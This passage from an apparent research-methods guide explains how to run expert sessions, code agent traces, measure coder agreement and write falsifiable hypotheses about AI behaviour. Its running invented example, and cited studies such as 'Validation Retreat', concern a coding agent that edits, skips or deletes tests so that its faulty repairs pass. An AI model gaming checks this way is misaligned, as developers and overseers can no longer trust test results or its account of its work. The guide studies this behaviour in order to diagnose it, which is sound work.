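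Dodge and colleagues first tried the method with 11 students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI. Each spent two hours alone with a researcher, thinking aloud while reviewing every third decision in a game and noting anything good, bad or interesting on index cards. Most found that the questions helped organise their thoughts, and different questions drew different kinds of answer. For example, participants mostly described the agent's output when asked what actually happened, but considered how the agent could produce a different output when asked what they would change.

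Experts can do more with a display that includes predictions they can check. A second study, with 22 students, compared two displays. One showed only the moves the agent had considered and a score for each, while the other also showed the future positions it had predicted. Participants who saw the predictions made 48 statements that drew on the display, while the others made 20. They could also compare a prediction with what happened next in the game, and some found an error by the agent that way. Those who saw only the moves and scores mostly disagreed with the agent's strategy.

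Neither study included people who worked without the review, so neither could show whether it helps. Khanna and colleagues made that comparison with 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games, enough to know the rules but not enough to make them experts. They randomly assigned each person to the review or to a freer search. Everyone watched the same game and saw the same diagrams, which contained ten known faults. The faults had occurred naturally in the agent's predictions, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot sessions rarely noticed the subtle ones.

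| | Free search (32 people) | After-action review (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Average score for finding the known faults | 8% | 23% |
| Average score for the accuracy of the reports | 12% | 18% |

Participants earned half the credit for locating a fault and half for describing it. More of the review group than of the other group found each of the ten faults, and one fault was found only by people in the review group. Khanna and colleagues say that people using the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The average scores differ by a factor of about three.

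The experiment doesn't show which part of the review made the difference. The review group had to explain why the agent acted as it did, say what they would change, and finish one row of the diagram before moving to the next. They could also label the problems they found. Participants whose labels named a concept, such as a wrong prediction or a miscounted army, tended to score higher, but better participants may have written better labels. The review group also spent more time on the task. Both groups predicted the agent's next move, so those predictions can't explain the gap.

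This finding fits Ericsson and Simon's warning that asking people for reasons changes how they think. The purpose of an expert study is to get good ideas about the network, so the change is welcome as long as the researcher doesn't present the result as the experts' spontaneous opinion. The review's questions would distort the results of a study meant to record how players naturally judge an agent.

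The experiment also suggests that improving the session may be more worthwhile than enlarging the panel. With the average scores as rough values of *p* in the discovery formula, a panel would need 20 people searching freely to have an 80% chance of finding a given fault, but only seven using the review. The faults varied in difficulty, and the scores include partial credit, so the true numbers could be quite different. Even so, recruiting another 13 experts would usually cost far more than preparing a list of questions.

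Since the researchers knew the faults in advance, the experiment also shows how much such a session can miss. The average participant in the better group earned less than a quarter of the possible credit, even though the faults were exaggerated. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that two hours was too short for the task. The low accuracy of the reports is harder to interpret, because repeated reports of the same fault earned no extra credit and participants were told that "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem". They therefore had good reason to report things that were not on the list.

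The organiser of an expert study can include a small positive control of the same kind. In the invented coding example, she could instruct one version of the agent to edit the tests whenever a file name contains a certain word, and have a few engineers read its traces. The planted cause should be about as subtle as the causes she hopes to find, and these traces must stay separate from the rest.

### Working alone before any discussion

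Experts should write down their explanations before they hear anyone else's. If the first speaker blames long error messages, the others will look for long messages, and someone with a different idea may decide it's not worth mentioning. The researcher then can't tell whether five engineers noticed the pattern or one did. Kaur and colleagues similarly recommend that each member of a hospital care team review a network's diagnosis individually before the team discusses it. They also suggest, on theoretical grounds, that people understand a network less well if they receive an explanation before they have had time to reflect on its output.

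Two established methods build solitary work into a group process. In a nominal group, the members first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time until none are left, discuss each idea only to clarify it, and vote privately. This prevents a confident speaker from dominating while ideas are being collected. Experts can also build on what they hear, which they can't do in separate interviews. In a Delphi study, the members answer a questionnaire anonymously and without meeting, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. This suits experts who live far apart or differ in rank, but it takes weeks.

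Both methods usually end in a ranking or a consensus, which an exploratory study doesn't need. A vote tends to remove suggestions that only one person made, even though that person may have been the only one with the relevant knowledge. In a Delphi study, members may also move towards the majority just because it is the majority. The researcher should keep the full first-round list and treat any later agreement as information about the discussion. A vote can still help decide what to test first when money is short.

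The experts should not see the team's own results either. If the researcher mentions that edited tests seem more common with long messages, an engineer who then notices the same pattern adds no independent evidence, because her opinion was no longer free to conflict with the team's. The chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, for example, assessed AlphaZero before he saw the researchers' measurements. Ideally, the person running the session doesn't know the results, since a change of tone can give them away. The team can show the experts its results at the end of the study. Their comments may be useful then, but the notes should clearly mark them as later additions.

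### A 90-minute session

The following plan is for one engineer and traces from the invented coding agent. It combines thinking aloud with the questions of an after-action review.

| Minutes | What happens | Sample prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The researcher explains what the agent receives and can do, and how often it edits the tests. | "There may be no pattern here, or several." |
| 10–20 | The engineer practises thinking aloud on a trace that isn't part of the study. | "Please keep talking." |
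| 20–60 | She reads eight traces, five minutes each, in random order. The second half of each trace is hidden at first. | "What will the agent do next, and how sure are you?" "What did it do? Leave out the reasons for now." "What might have led to that?" |
| 60–75 | She writes down her explanations and considers each in turn. | "What else could have caused this?" "What would you have to see to change your mind?" |
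| 75–85 | The researcher asks about things she hasn't mentioned. | "Did any run succeed for the wrong reason?" "Was anything missing that you expected to see?" |
| 85–90 | She marks her most and least certain explanations. | "Please don't discuss the traces with other participants until the study is over." |

The engineer predicts the outcome before seeing it because almost any outcome looks reasonable in hindsight. The researcher also learns from a wrong prediction what the engineer expected, which she may never have said otherwise. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues used prediction to get people to question the agent's choice instead of passively accepting it, though they did not measure the effect of prediction on its own.

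The expert's predictions shouldn't be used to test how well she understands the agent. If half the eight traces end in edited tests, someone guessing at random will get at least six right about one time in seven. In an earlier Oregon State experiment, 124 people predicted 14 moves by a different game-playing agent. Their success varied greatly from move to move, and the experiment found no evidence that they improved with practice.

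Describing the trace before explaining it separates what happened from the engineer's interpretation. Another reader can check that "it opened the test file before the source file", but "it gave up on the bug" already contains an explanation. If she starts with a remark like that, the researcher can ask which step she means.

The questions about rival causes and what would change the expert's mind guard against settling too early on an explanation. One participant in the Delft study decided from a few pictures that the network relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then found pictures that seemed to confirm this, but did not work out which colours and species were affected or look for other faults. An engineer who suspects message length might name the difficulty of the bug as a rival cause, and say that she would drop her idea if the agent repaired the code just as often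 when the message was long and the bug was easy. The researcher can start designing a test from her answers.

The prompt about success for the wrong reason comes late because it directs the engineer's attention. The Delft participants needed that kind of prompting, but the researcher should mark whatever follows it as prompted, and do the same after giving a hint to someone who is stuck. Balayn and colleagues found that describing how other participants had used the tool was enough for struggling participants to find faults. In an expert study, such a hint should explain how to look through the traces without mentioning what anyone else found.

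Eight traces are too few to reveal a weak tendency, so the engineer can read another two dozen in her own time and add to her list before a short second conversation. The researcher should also try the plan with one or two people whose remarks won't be used in the study. Dodge and colleagues had planned to cover more of the game, but decided to review only every third decision after timing their pilot participants.

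## Turning session records into candidate explanations

After the sessions, the researcher has recordings, notes and written lists in which the same idea may appear in several wordings, often within a description of what the agent did. Social scientists have the same problem with interview transcripts. One of their methods is grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. It suits an exploratory study because the analyst builds categories from the material rather than starting with a list of expected findings.

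Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe three stages of coding in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. In open coding, the analyst attaches a short descriptive label to each passage of interest. In axial coding, she links labels from different documents and groups them into categories. In theoretical coding, she combines the categories into a single account. An expert study needs the first two stages but should usually skip the third, because a single account tends to leave out the rival explanations that a later test has to distinguish.

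### Observation and explanation

Even when the researcher asks for a description first, many remarks mix what happened with a reason for it. The researcher should separate the two before labelling anything, as in these invented remarks about the coding agent.

| Remark | What anyone can check | Explanation the engineer adds |
|---|---|---|
| "It edited the test file because the message was long." | The agent edited a test. The error message has 180 lines. | The length of the message led to the edit. |
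| "It gave up after the second patch." | Two patches failed, and the next edit was to a test. | Repeated failure makes the agent stop repairing the code. |
| "It changed the expected value without opening the source file." | The order in which the agent opened and edited files. | None. |
| "We told it to make the tests pass, so it did." | The instructions contain those words. | The agent follows the instructions literally. |
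| "That test was wrong anyway." | The test contradicts the program's documentation. | The edit was a proper repair. |

Some remarks will fail the check in the middle column. An engineer may misremember the order of two steps, or think the agent tampered with a test that it had in fact written itself. Reading the trace more carefully won't settle the questions in the right-hand column, such as whether the length of the message led to the edit, because the same trace could have had another cause.

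### Building a codebook

The researcher labels the two columns separately, so "test edited after failed patches" names a behaviour and "repeated failure" names a possible reason for it. She uses constant comparison, checking each new remark against the earlier ones under the same label and changing the label if they don't belong together.

Suppose an engineer in the invented study later remarks that the agent "tried three patches and then commented out the check". The researcher groups this with the second remark in the table. Another engineer says that the agent "skipped the test as soon as it saw a library was missing". In this case the agent hadn't tried to repair anything, so the researcher adds the label "test edited without a repair attempt" and goes back through the earlier remarks. The remark about the unopened source file also fits the new label.

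The codebook records what each label covers. An entry might read:

> **Test edited after failed patches** means that the agent changes, skips or deletes a test that existed before the run, after at least one of its own changes to the program has failed that test. Edits that the task asked for don't count. For example, the agent might change a test's expected value after two of its patches fail that test.

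This entry does not give a reason for the edit. Each explanation has its own entry, which lists the engineers who offered it, whether the researcher had prompted them, and the lines of the trace they pointed to.

Deciding whether two labels mean the same thing takes some judgement. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted failures of programs that use language models to plan and act. They merged labels that named the same mechanism, split similar-looking failures that differed in cause, diagnostic signs or remedy, and kept a category only if it helped someone diagnose or fix a problem. A useful rule for explanations is to keep two separate if some measurement could support one and count against the other. "The message was long" and "the message was cluttered" should stay separate because a researcher can lengthen a message without cluttering it.

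The experts' wording is a poor guide to which labels to merge, as an early study of bird pictures illustrates. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed five people heatmaps of the features that contributed most to a network's identification of twelve bird species. Each person sorted the heatmaps into groups, named the groups, and left out any that made no sense to them, roughly 20% to 40% for most species.

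Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared each pair of people by matching groups that contained the same heatmaps, ignoring the groups' names. On average, 78% of the heatmaps that both people had sorted fell into matching groups when each group could have only one partner. The figure rose to 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's. For example, one person's "Eye" matched another's "Head", "Eye" and "Head and Wing". The names agreed much less consistently, and the researchers concluded that their exact meanings "should not be trusted".

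The researcher can compare remarks by looking at what the engineers pointed to. If one complains about "noise" and another about "verbose output", but both point to the same 150 lines, they probably mean the same problem. Two engineers who say "too long" may mean different things if one points to the error message and the other to the whole trace.

Saturation, the point at which further sessions add no new categories, applies only to the people and material in the study. Sessions with engineers from elsewhere, or with other traces, might still add many more.

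### Checking that two people use a label the same way

To count how many runs show a behaviour, a researcher needs a label that two people, each working alone with the codebook, apply to nearly the same runs. For example, two coders might each check 100 runs of the hypothetical agent for "test edited after failed patches".

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
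| First coder: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 runs, so the observed agreement *pₒ* is 0.85. But they would agree on many runs even if they handed out their labels at random. The first coder says yes to 30% and the second to 25%, so the agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = (0.30 × 0.25) + (0.70 × 0.75) = 0.60

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the coders achieved:

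κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call a value above 0.6 substantial and one above 0.8 nearly perfect. With only 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.45 to 0.80, so the coders can't be sure that their agreement on the label is even substantial.

Kappa can also be low when coders agree on almost everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of two graders who both pass 85 items, both fail five, and split on the other ten, five each way. They agree on 90% of the items, but chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.44. If both graders pass everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Both problems can arise with rare behaviour such as editing the tests, so it's best to publish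 kappa along with the four counts (both pass, both fail, and the splits in each direction).

A low kappa usually means the codebook needs work. In a pilot, Li and colleagues got kappas of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because their categories had unclear boundaries. They rewrote the rules, and a second person practised on separate records before labelling a new sample without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa for the type of failure was then 0.65 on 150 records from the software site GitHub and 0.72 on 80 from research papers. Practising on separate records is a good precaution because coders who relabel records they have already argued about may remember what they decided.

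A high kappa shows that people can apply a label consistently, but it doesn't show that an explanation is true. If the codebook defines a long message as one of more than 100 lines, two coders will agree almost perfectly whether or not length has any effect on the agent. They could agree just as well on the label "edited the test because the message was long" by applying it whenever a session has both a long message and an edited test. Someone who read only the kappa might then take it as evidence that the long message caused the edit.

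### How researchers have read agent traces

Several teams have used these methods on traces from real agents. One of the best-known results is MAST, a list of 14 ways that systems of cooperating agents fail. According to Lu and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues derived it in 2025 by reading more than 150 traces.

The categories a team finds depend largely on the records it reads. When Li and colleagues compared MAST with their own 65 types of failure, each of MAST's 14 types had at least one counterpart, but 63% of their GitHub records belonged to types that MAST lacks. MAST is about agents working together, and many of the GitHub records concern outside services that broke down. The size of the gap is uncertain. For 50 records, comparing types implied that MAST couldn't express 33, while reading the records one by one gave 39. The two methods gave the same answer for only 36 of the 50.

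Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, studied agents much like the invented one. Two doctoral students, each with more than seven years of Python experience, separately read 50 traces from one coding agent and combined their labels into nine preliminary categories. With two other experienced programmers, they then coded 150 problems that at least one of three tools had failed to solve. Two people read each case, and anyone could propose a change to the codebook. Kappa between pairs of coders ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 for both the kind of failure and the step where the decisive failure appeared. The 150 cases required no further categories, which the team took as a sign of saturation.

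The final list has nine main categories and 25 subcategories. One subcategory, "Validation Retreat", covers the behaviour in the invented example, where a tool changes a test to suit its own faulty repair. In one case, the agent's first patch failed and it rewrote the test script, saying the new version would "better match real Django usage" (Django is a framework for building websites). The notes should record this reason as something the agent wrote, because the trace doesn't show that it was why the agent changed the script.

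In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the step at which each failed run went irrecoverably wrong. Three people read traces of agents handling customer service for a shop, incidents in cloud services, and open-ended work with websites and files. They first marked every failure with its step, a short description and a reason. They then chose the critical failure, which was the earliest one from which the agent didn't recover. Marking every failure first helps because most long runs go wrong more than once. The 44 traces of web and file work contained 295 failures.

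The readers arrived at nine categories, froze the definitions and applied them to 45 more traces from nine other task domains. This is a better check than saturation because the new traces weren't used to make the list. A repeat of the check would need to let readers answer "none of these", since a list will seem to fit any trace if they must pick something from it. The reported kappa averages 0.89 across pairs of readers, but it comes from 30 traces in the original three domains, so it doesn't show how consistently people can use the categories in other domains.

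Calling a step the "critical failure" is also an explanation, because it implies that the run would have succeeded if that step had gone differently. Three people can agree on the step and still be wrong. Jarmak describes using a counterfactual test to distinguish a plausible cause from a symptom. Here, that could mean correcting the step and letting the agent continue.

Both teams read failed runs, but agents may retreat from a failing test or misread a tool's output about as often in successful runs. Reading the runs is also slow. Liu and colleagues spent about 720 person-hours on it, and Barke and colleagues spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 traces.

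### Language models as additional readers

Lu and colleagues built a program, AutoTraceGT, in which language models do the reading. It works in rounds:

1. The program draws a batch of 30 traces at random.
2. One model reads each trace in sections and writes labels of two to five words. Each label comes with the steps it refers to and a short quotation as evidence.
3. A second model groups the labels from the batch into categories. It defines each category and marks whether the supporting traces succeeded, failed or did both.
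4. A third model compares these categories with the codebook so far. It adds, merges, splits or flags categories and logs every change, and its instructions tell it to merge where it can.
5. The rounds stop once fewer than 20% of the third model's actions add a category in two consecutive rounds.
6. A final model chooses a core category and writes an account that connects the others to it.

The stopping rule is looser than the usual idea of saturation. Lu and colleagues describe it in their main text as a limit on the number of new categories, but in their settings and results it is a limit on the share of additions, so a run can stop while new categories are still appearing. To check whether the instruction to prefer merging was producing saturation artificially, they also ran the program without it. The program still met the stopping rule on the same kind of coding traces, but ended with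 26 categories instead of 20. Reaching saturation therefore doesn't mean that a program, or a person, has found the one right number of categories.

Lu and colleagues compared the program with human coders by running it on failed traces that other researchers had already coded by hand. They measured recall, the share of the human categories that the program covered, and precision, the share of the program's categories that matched a human one.

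| Tasks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulated home | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| General questions for an assistant | 73.7% | 63.2% |
| Online shopping | 90.9% | 88.9% |

These figures are approximate. The human list for shopping had ten categories, and no whole number out of ten makes 90.9%. The figures also depend on a language model, GPT-5, which matched the categories. Two graduate students checked its results on 100 pairs of categories, and their agreement with it (kappa 0.66 and 0.76) was close to their agreement with each other (0.74). On the 87 pairs where the students agreed with each other, they disagreed with GPT-5 on eight, and seven of those were matches it had missed.

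The program can score low on precision because it finds real behaviour that the human categories miss. The same students examined the 17 categories that had no human counterpart and judged that all of them described real behaviour, 14 of them failures. In one, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. Producing a complete codebook with a small model costs less than two dollars.

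The program doesn't count as another independent expert, though, because models and people may both pick out whatever is most conspicuous. Four models from the same company were used for most of the reading. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that models may share biases, and say that people should treat the categories as "hypotheses for human review". Most of the categories aren't yet candidate explanations by the stricter definition used here, because they name a behaviour without giving a reason for it. Some also contain more interpretation than they seem to. For example, the core category for shopping was "ritualized non-diagnostic search". Anyone can check whether the agent repeated a search, but calling the search "ritualized" is an interpretation of why the agent repeated it.

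For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts read traces of agents that carry out scientific projects from the first idea to the finished report. Three of the experts then labelled 50 traces and revised the categories over five rounds, until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. This produced a list of 45 failure patterns, which a model judge applied to 800 traces.

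The judge agreed with the experts much more closely when it could see more than the transcript. A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, had a kappa of 0.53 with the experts on individual patterns. A judge that could also open the agent's code, data and logs, and had to cite evidence for each failure, reached 0.75. Many failures are invisible in the transcript, such as a report that describes a method the agent never ran. The comparison used the 50 traces on which the experts had refined the list, so agreement on new traces could be lower. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in labels about how deeply an agent thought than in labels that can be checked against a file.

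Agreement between a person and a model can't replace agreement between people, and Li and colleagues report the two separately. Their main coder and a language model had a kappa of 0.81 on the names of failures in the GitHub records, but the main coder and a second human coder had only 0.65 on failure types in a sample of the same records. Seeing only the first figure would lead a reader to think the categories are clearer than they are. The gap may have arisen because the labelling process included suggestions from a language model, which drew the main coder towards the model's answers, while the second coder worked without seeing model output.

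In an expert study, it therefore seems best to use a model after the experts have done their part. The model can search the rest of the open traces for cases that do and don't fit an engineer's remark, which few engineers have time to do. The codebook should mark any category the model proposes, and neither the model nor the engineers should have access to the closed tasks.

### Whether the categories are useful

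Describing failures in detail, as all these lists do, doesn't fix them. An engineer who learns that 5% of failures are "Validation Retreats" still doesn't know what to change. Fei and colleagues conclude that agents fail to check and revise their own work, but say they did not test whether changing the software around the model would help.

Liu and colleagues' traces suggested that agents often persist with a bad plan, so they added a second agent to supervise and correct the first. The pair solved 24 of 108 problems that the original agent had failed. This is encouraging, particularly since the gains were largest in the checking stage, where the team had seen agents get stuck. But an agent will solve some failed problems if it tries again, and a developer could have thought of adding a supervisor without reading any traces. The supervisor may therefore help, but it is unclear how much the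 categories contributed to the idea.

The objection is weaker for an expert study, where the codebook only has to help the researcher decide what to test. She needs new data to find out whether a category can predict failure on new runs.

### Ranking the candidates

A few sessions can produce more candidate explanations than there is time to test. Researchers can compare them by how much it would matter if each were true, how plausible each is, whether a test could distinguish it from the alternatives, and how much work the test would take.

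The number of remarks is a poor measure of importance because it depends on what people notice and choose to report. In Li and colleagues' data, failures of outside services and tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of the records from research papers. The researcher can get a better estimate by counting the open traces an explanation could apply to.

The open traces and earlier research can help in judging whether an explanation is plausible. Liu and colleagues found that coding tools did best on problems with the shortest descriptions and worse as descriptions approached 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Success rose again beyond that length, which the team attributes to the error logs and code examples that long descriptions tend to contain. A long error message could also help the invented agent by giving it more information about the bug. This makes the engineers'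 idea less likely in its simple form, and suggests that a test should add length without adding information.

For the invented agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Candidate explanation | Importance | Plausibility | Distinctness | Cost of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It loses track of long error messages. | 120 of the 200 open tasks have one. | All five engineers suggested it, but the agent edited tests just as often when messages were short. | Good, if the test changes only the length. | Low |
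| It takes "make the tests pass" literally. | The words appear in every task. | One engineer suggested it. It can't by itself explain why only some tasks are affected. | Good. No rival depends on the wording. | Low |
| It edits tests once its patches keep failing. | It could apply to any task the agent finds hard. | It fits several traces. | Poor. Hard bugs cause more failed patches. | High, because the researcher must intervene during a run. |
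| It edits tests when a bug involves many files. | It would affect large projects most. | Two engineers suggested it. | Poor. Such bugs also produce long messages. | High, because changing the bug changes the task. |

Adding up the scores in the four columns would be misleading, because high plausibility doesn't make up for a test that can't distinguish an explanation from its rivals. The first two candidates should be tested first, since both tests take little effort and leave the bug unchanged. The wording of the instructions is one of them, even though only one engineer mentioned it, because it would affect every task and takes a minute to change. The other two stay in the codebook as rivals.

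## Writing hypotheses that data can reject

Even a promising explanation is usually too vague to test. If an engineer says that the invented coding agent loses track of long error messages, it isn't clear what result would show she is wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this is the main weakness of interpretability research, the study of how networks produce their outputs. They complain that researchers rarely commit to a specific, falsifiable hypothesis, one that some possible result would contradict. Researchers also often fail to state the null outcome, the result to expect if the supposed effect doesn't exist.

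In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many heatmap methods still produced nearly the same picture. The pictures often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. People notice edges too, so a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears looks convincing whether or not the network uses them. Looking at more heatmaps of trained networks could not have revealed this problem, because finding it required a comparison with a case where the heatmap should have changed.

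Leavitt and Morcos don't want researchers to give up intuition or pictures. A visual method can be useful by supplying an idea for another method to test, and so can an expert's remark.

They also show how to strengthen a hypothesis, starting with the claim that feature-selective neurons (units that respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves) are "the foundation" of how a network functions. Nobody could refute this, because "foundation" has no measurable meaning. A second version predicts that such neurons exist, which could be false, but confirming it would reveal little about whether they matter. A third predicts that disabling them will make the network less accurate. The strongest predicts that accuracy on round objects will fall in proportion to how selective the disabled curve neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread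 across many neurons, in which case disabling those patterns should reduce accuracy more.

The criticism still applies to much of the field. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who intervene inside networks come closer to the standard, but many of their claims fall short. Altering a supposed feature may change several behaviours at once, or work on one input but not on a similar one. They judged four common families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and no family met all three criteria.

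*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to emotional scenes in a dead salmon. The paper collects reports of methods that find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights, and recommends running the same analysis on such a network as a null comparison. It exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, so expert sessions don't need this comparison, but a claim based on them does once someone presents it as tested.

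### Rewriting one remark

Suppose an engineer in the invented study says the coding agent "panics when the error is long". Eimer and colleagues suggest checking that a hypothesis fits the standards of its field, is clear and simple, can be tested with the resources available, and is specific enough to reject. They warn against hypotheses such as "our method is better", because "better", like "panics", can mean many things.

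The researcher first has to specify the behaviour. "Panics" could mean a burst of hasty edits or a failure to rerun the tests, so she checks the recording to see which line the engineer pointed to. That line shows the agent deleting a test. She uses the codebook's definition of an edited test, but drops the condition that one of the agent's patches must have failed first.

She will run the agent ten times on each version of a task and measure the share of runs in which it edits a test. The task remains the unit of analysis.

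The supposed cause is a long error message, but "long" could mean the number of lines, the number of words or the message's share of everything the agent reads. She chooses lines, and compares ten with 200. Messages that are naturally long also differ from short ones in content, so she makes each long message by adding routine log output, unrelated to the bug, to a short one. She keeps the original ten lines together at the top. Otherwise the useful part would be harder to find, and she would be testing clutter as well as length.

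The remark implies a direction, which is that longer messages lead to more edited tests. The researcher also has to decide on the smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that would be worth acting on. She picks five percentage points, or one extra edited test in every 20 runs. The null is that the added lines make no difference to how often the agent edits the tests. The hypothesis now reads:

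> On the closed tasks, the share of runs in which the agent edits an existing test is at least five percentage points higher when the error message has 200 lines than when it has ten. The added lines contain no information about the bug.

The test will estimate the difference and give a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data. An interval from 7 to 17 points would support the hypothesis, and one from −3 to 3 would count against it. An interval from 1 to 4 would suggest that length has an effect, but one too small to matter. An interval from −2 to 12 would be inconclusive, and it would be a mistake to report from it that length doesn't matter.

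There are at least two rival explanations. One is that harder bugs produce longer messages, and the engineer was noticing the difficulty rather than the length. The other is that long messages push the instructions out of context, the text the model can take into account. Some programs that run agents shorten or drop earlier text when the total gets too long. The researcher can check the logs to see whether this happened, but instructions that stay in context might also have less influence if a lot of text follows them.

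She can separate these explanations by making two more versions of each task that repeat the instructions after the error message. The table gives invented predictions for the share of runs with an edited test.

| Explanation | 10 lines | 200 lines | 10 lines, instructions repeated | 200 lines, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difficulty of the bug matters, not the length of the message. | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
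| The agent loses track of a long message. | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| A long message pushes out the instructions. | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Repeating the instructions might reduce the number of edited tests at any message length, so she should compare how much that number rises from ten lines to 200 with and without the repetition. If the rise disappears when the instructions are repeated, the engineer was right that length matters but probably wrong about why. The reason affects the fix, because a developer could then repeat the instructions without changing the error messages.

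### Four kinds of claim

The padding test concerns cause and effect, but a remark about a network can lead to other kinds of claim, which need different tests.

| Claim | Invented example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs. | The agent sometimes edits the tests. | Count how often it happens in a random sample. |
| The behaviour goes with a feature of the input. | It happens more often on tasks with long messages. | Compare tasks that have long messages with tasks that don't. |
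| The feature causes the behaviour. | Lengthening the message makes it happen more often. | Change the length and nothing else. |
| An internal component carries the behaviour. | Part of the network responds to length and leads the agent to edit the tests. | Alter that part, and compare the result with altering other parts. |

Researchers often have evidence that two things are correlated but write as though one caused the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies this as a recurring problem in research on the internals of language models. The mismatch is easier to spot if researchers write down which kind of claim they are making before they choose a test.

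A feature can also cause a behaviour without correlating with it in ordinary data. On the 200 open tasks, the invented agent edited the tests equally often with long and short messages. Length could still make it more likely to edit the tests if long messages also tend to contain information that helps it repair the code instead, since the two effects might cancel out. The padded messages would reveal this because they add length without the information.

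Claims about internal components are the hardest to establish. Researchers found a neuron in a language network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which disabling this "sentiment neuron" had little effect on the network's ability to judge sentiment. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the internal features that respond most selectively often don't have the largest effect on the output. But disabling a component can make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may compensate.

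Even a component with a clear effect can be hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues imagine an English-to-Spanish translation network with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form for "doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell from similar sentences whether the neuron responds to the profession or to the gender. Testing this requires sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs.

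Most expert studies can claim that a feature causes the behaviour without specifying which internal component is responsible. Engineers who read traces see only inputs and outputs, so their remarks give little reason to favour one component over another.

### A hypothesis borrowed from psychology

A hypothesis can also come from experts on a different subject, such as how children learn. Children who learn a new word for an object tend to extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether image networks have a similar shape bias. They studied Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

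The researchers needed pictures in which shape and colour would lead to different answers, so they used sets of three: a probe object, an object of the same shape in a different colour, and an object of the same colour in a different shape. In one set, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork and the colour match a silver guitar capo. Inception turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the probe received the label of whichever match had the more similar list. The shape-bias score was the share of probes that received the shape match's label. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference, and a lower score would mean a preference for colour.

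Inception scored 0.68 on photographs from earlier psychology experiments and 0.97 on pictures that one of the researchers collected from the web in about two days. It favoured shape on both sets. The first set was less varied than its 50 triples suggest, because it showed ten groups of objects on five backgrounds each.

Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting values. On the psychology photographs, their scores averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05, although all the copies were almost equally accurate at recognising objects. Testing a claim about networks of this type therefore requires several trained networks, each counted as one observation. The researchers said their test did not show how the bias arises inside the network.

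The result shows only that these networks relied more on shape than on colour in this test. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet usually classified the pictures by texture, while people usually classified them by shape. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because shape was competing with texture rather than colour. A hypothesis that a network "relies on shape" should therefore name the feature that shape is compared with.

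The texture test has also drawn criticism. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the textures carried colour and parts of outlines with them, so the pictures did not isolate texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula for the score:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither object. A network that gave 20 shape answers, ten texture answers and 970 other answers would score 67%, even though it had failed to recognise almost everything. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that such pictures show which cue wins when the two conflict but not how much the network depends on either cue in ordinary pictures, where shape and texture agree. Anyone who builds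 special inputs to test an expert's idea should check that the hypothesis is about the same situation as the inputs.

### Checking whether the statement predicts anything

Before running a full test, the researcher can check whether a hypothesis is clear enough to use. She gives it to someone who did not attend the sessions and asks them to predict what the network will do on cases they haven't seen. If the predictions are no better than guesses, the hypothesis is probably wrong or too vague.

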